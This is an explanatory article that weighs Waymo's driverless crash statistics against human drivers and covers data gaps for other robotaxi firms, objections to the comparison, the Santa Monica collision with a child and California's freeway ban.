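Better driving also can't reduce these totals much further. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions and 23 followed from an earlier crash. Teoh and colleagues found 15 front-to-rear crashes between a driverless Waymo and one other vehicle, and in 13 of them the other vehicle ran into the Waymo. If Waymo eliminated every injury crash except front-to-rear collisions and those that followed from an earlier crash, its advantage would rise only from 82% to 89%.

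Most of that advantage was already present in the first 7.1 million miles. It probably comes from years of earlier development and from traits that don't depend on learning from failures, such as never driving drunk and watching every direction at once.

### Why nobody can compare software versions

The best test of an update would compare crash rates before and after it, on the same streets and with the same model of car. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in injury crashes, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles, which would take more than two and a half years at Waymo's pace. Counting every reported crash would shorten this to about four months per version, but many of those crashes are trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile an hour.

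Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, analysed 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The crash reports listed only three software versions, and two had too little data for a useful comparison. Crash rates ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin, so moving cars between cities could change the overall rate more than a software update does. Waymo also now runs two generations of its system with different hardware, which makes comparisons over time harder.

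Waymo combines all its releases for the same statistical reason. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation, which would at least let outsiders separate growth and location from other changes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion", according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

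### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Teoh and colleagues calculated a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies published little or no mileage data. Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but calculating a rate would also require the number of miles driven.

The mix of crash types gives some information even without mileage data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang found that in the more serious front-to-rear crashes, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about one-eighth as often as another vehicle ran into it. Excluding the largest operator, the figure was one-seventh, but the other companies had so few crashes that it could be as high as 45%. Even a reliable figure would show only what kinds of crashes those companies have, not how many.

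Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised by the end of September. Based on Waymo's figures for Austin, human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars about one. Counting Tesla's injury crashes on its unsupervised miles alone would therefore give a first indication of whether its crash rate is closer to that of human drivers or Waymo's cars. Human drivers would have had fewer than one serious-injury crash over the same distance, so comparing serious injuries would require much more Tesla mileage.

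NHTSA's reporting order does not cover Baidu's driving in China. A fair comparison would need crashes per mile, counted by similar rules, and a benchmark from human drivers in the same Chinese cities. Ride totals can't replace either. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry.

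### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be too low a standard for self-driving cars. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating a population that includes drunk and distracted drivers does not make a fleet safe. But Waymo might also pass a stricter test, since sober, attentive drivers would need an injury crash rate 5.6 times lower than the average to match it.

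An insurance study that Waymo cites covered 25 million miles and compared its cars with recent models that people drove. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims and 86% fewer property-damage claims, so newer cars don't explain its advantage over human drivers either.

Another objection is that Waymo itself publishes the comparison. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, and Teoh and colleagues independently found a similar result. But outside researchers also use crash reports written by the companies. Jang used a language model to classify, from these reports, which vehicle had run into the other. In 26 crashes, separate data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car had run into the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang attributes the discrepancy to the way companies describe their crashes.

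Companies can also leave out important facts. In 2023 a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash and later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA over it. Serious crashes are hard to hide for long, so underreporting probably affects minor ones more.

Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes, and that empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and those deployments fell by 95%. Having fewer people at risk is also a real safety benefit, though it shrinks if robotaxis add traffic.

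Waymo's analysis and the one by Teoh and colleagues both leave out freeways, so neither shows how safely the cars drive there. They don't cover snow either. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies are now allowed to operate them.

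### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child. Using its model of an attentive human driver, Waymo estimated that such a driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

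This is one of seven pedestrian injuries in the crash statistics, compared with about 93 that human drivers would have caused. If Waymo's model is right, the software even limited the harm in this case. But the model puts a human driver in the same situation, so it mainly tests how quickly a driver reacts once the child appears.

A careful driver might have been going more slowly already. It was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo had been cautious enough for such a street, and the NTSB opened its own.

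A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Over a given distance, equally hard braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour takes off 289 − 36 = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. A car that began braking at the same point at just under 16 miles an hour would have stopped before it reached the child. The Waymo may well have reacted better than most people would, but it may still have been driving too fast for that street.

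### How a fleet can crash less and still repeat strange mistakes

From its first day, driving software avoids the crashes that people cause by being drunk, tired or distracted. Its mistakes more often come from misinterpreting a scene that most people would find obvious, such as a row of cones across a lane.

Most of these mistakes do not cause a crash. The software that brakes for people and vehicles usually keeps working even when the car misapplies traffic rules, as it did when Waymos passed stopped school buses. Other drivers, road workers and police also get out of the way. A fleet can therefore repeat a mistake many times with almost no effect on its crash rate.

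Waymo's 24 entries into closed freeway lanes and construction zones in 2026 show how small that effect can be. If every one had injured someone, the total would have risen from 183 injury crashes to 207, still 80% below the human benchmark. Waymo's comparison would not have included them, because it leaves out freeways. It also doesn't count patients harmed when a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance.

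The California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November because of what its cars had done around road crews and police. The company's crash rate was falling at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. If the DMV had waited for the crash rate to rise, it would have had no reason to act until people were hurt.
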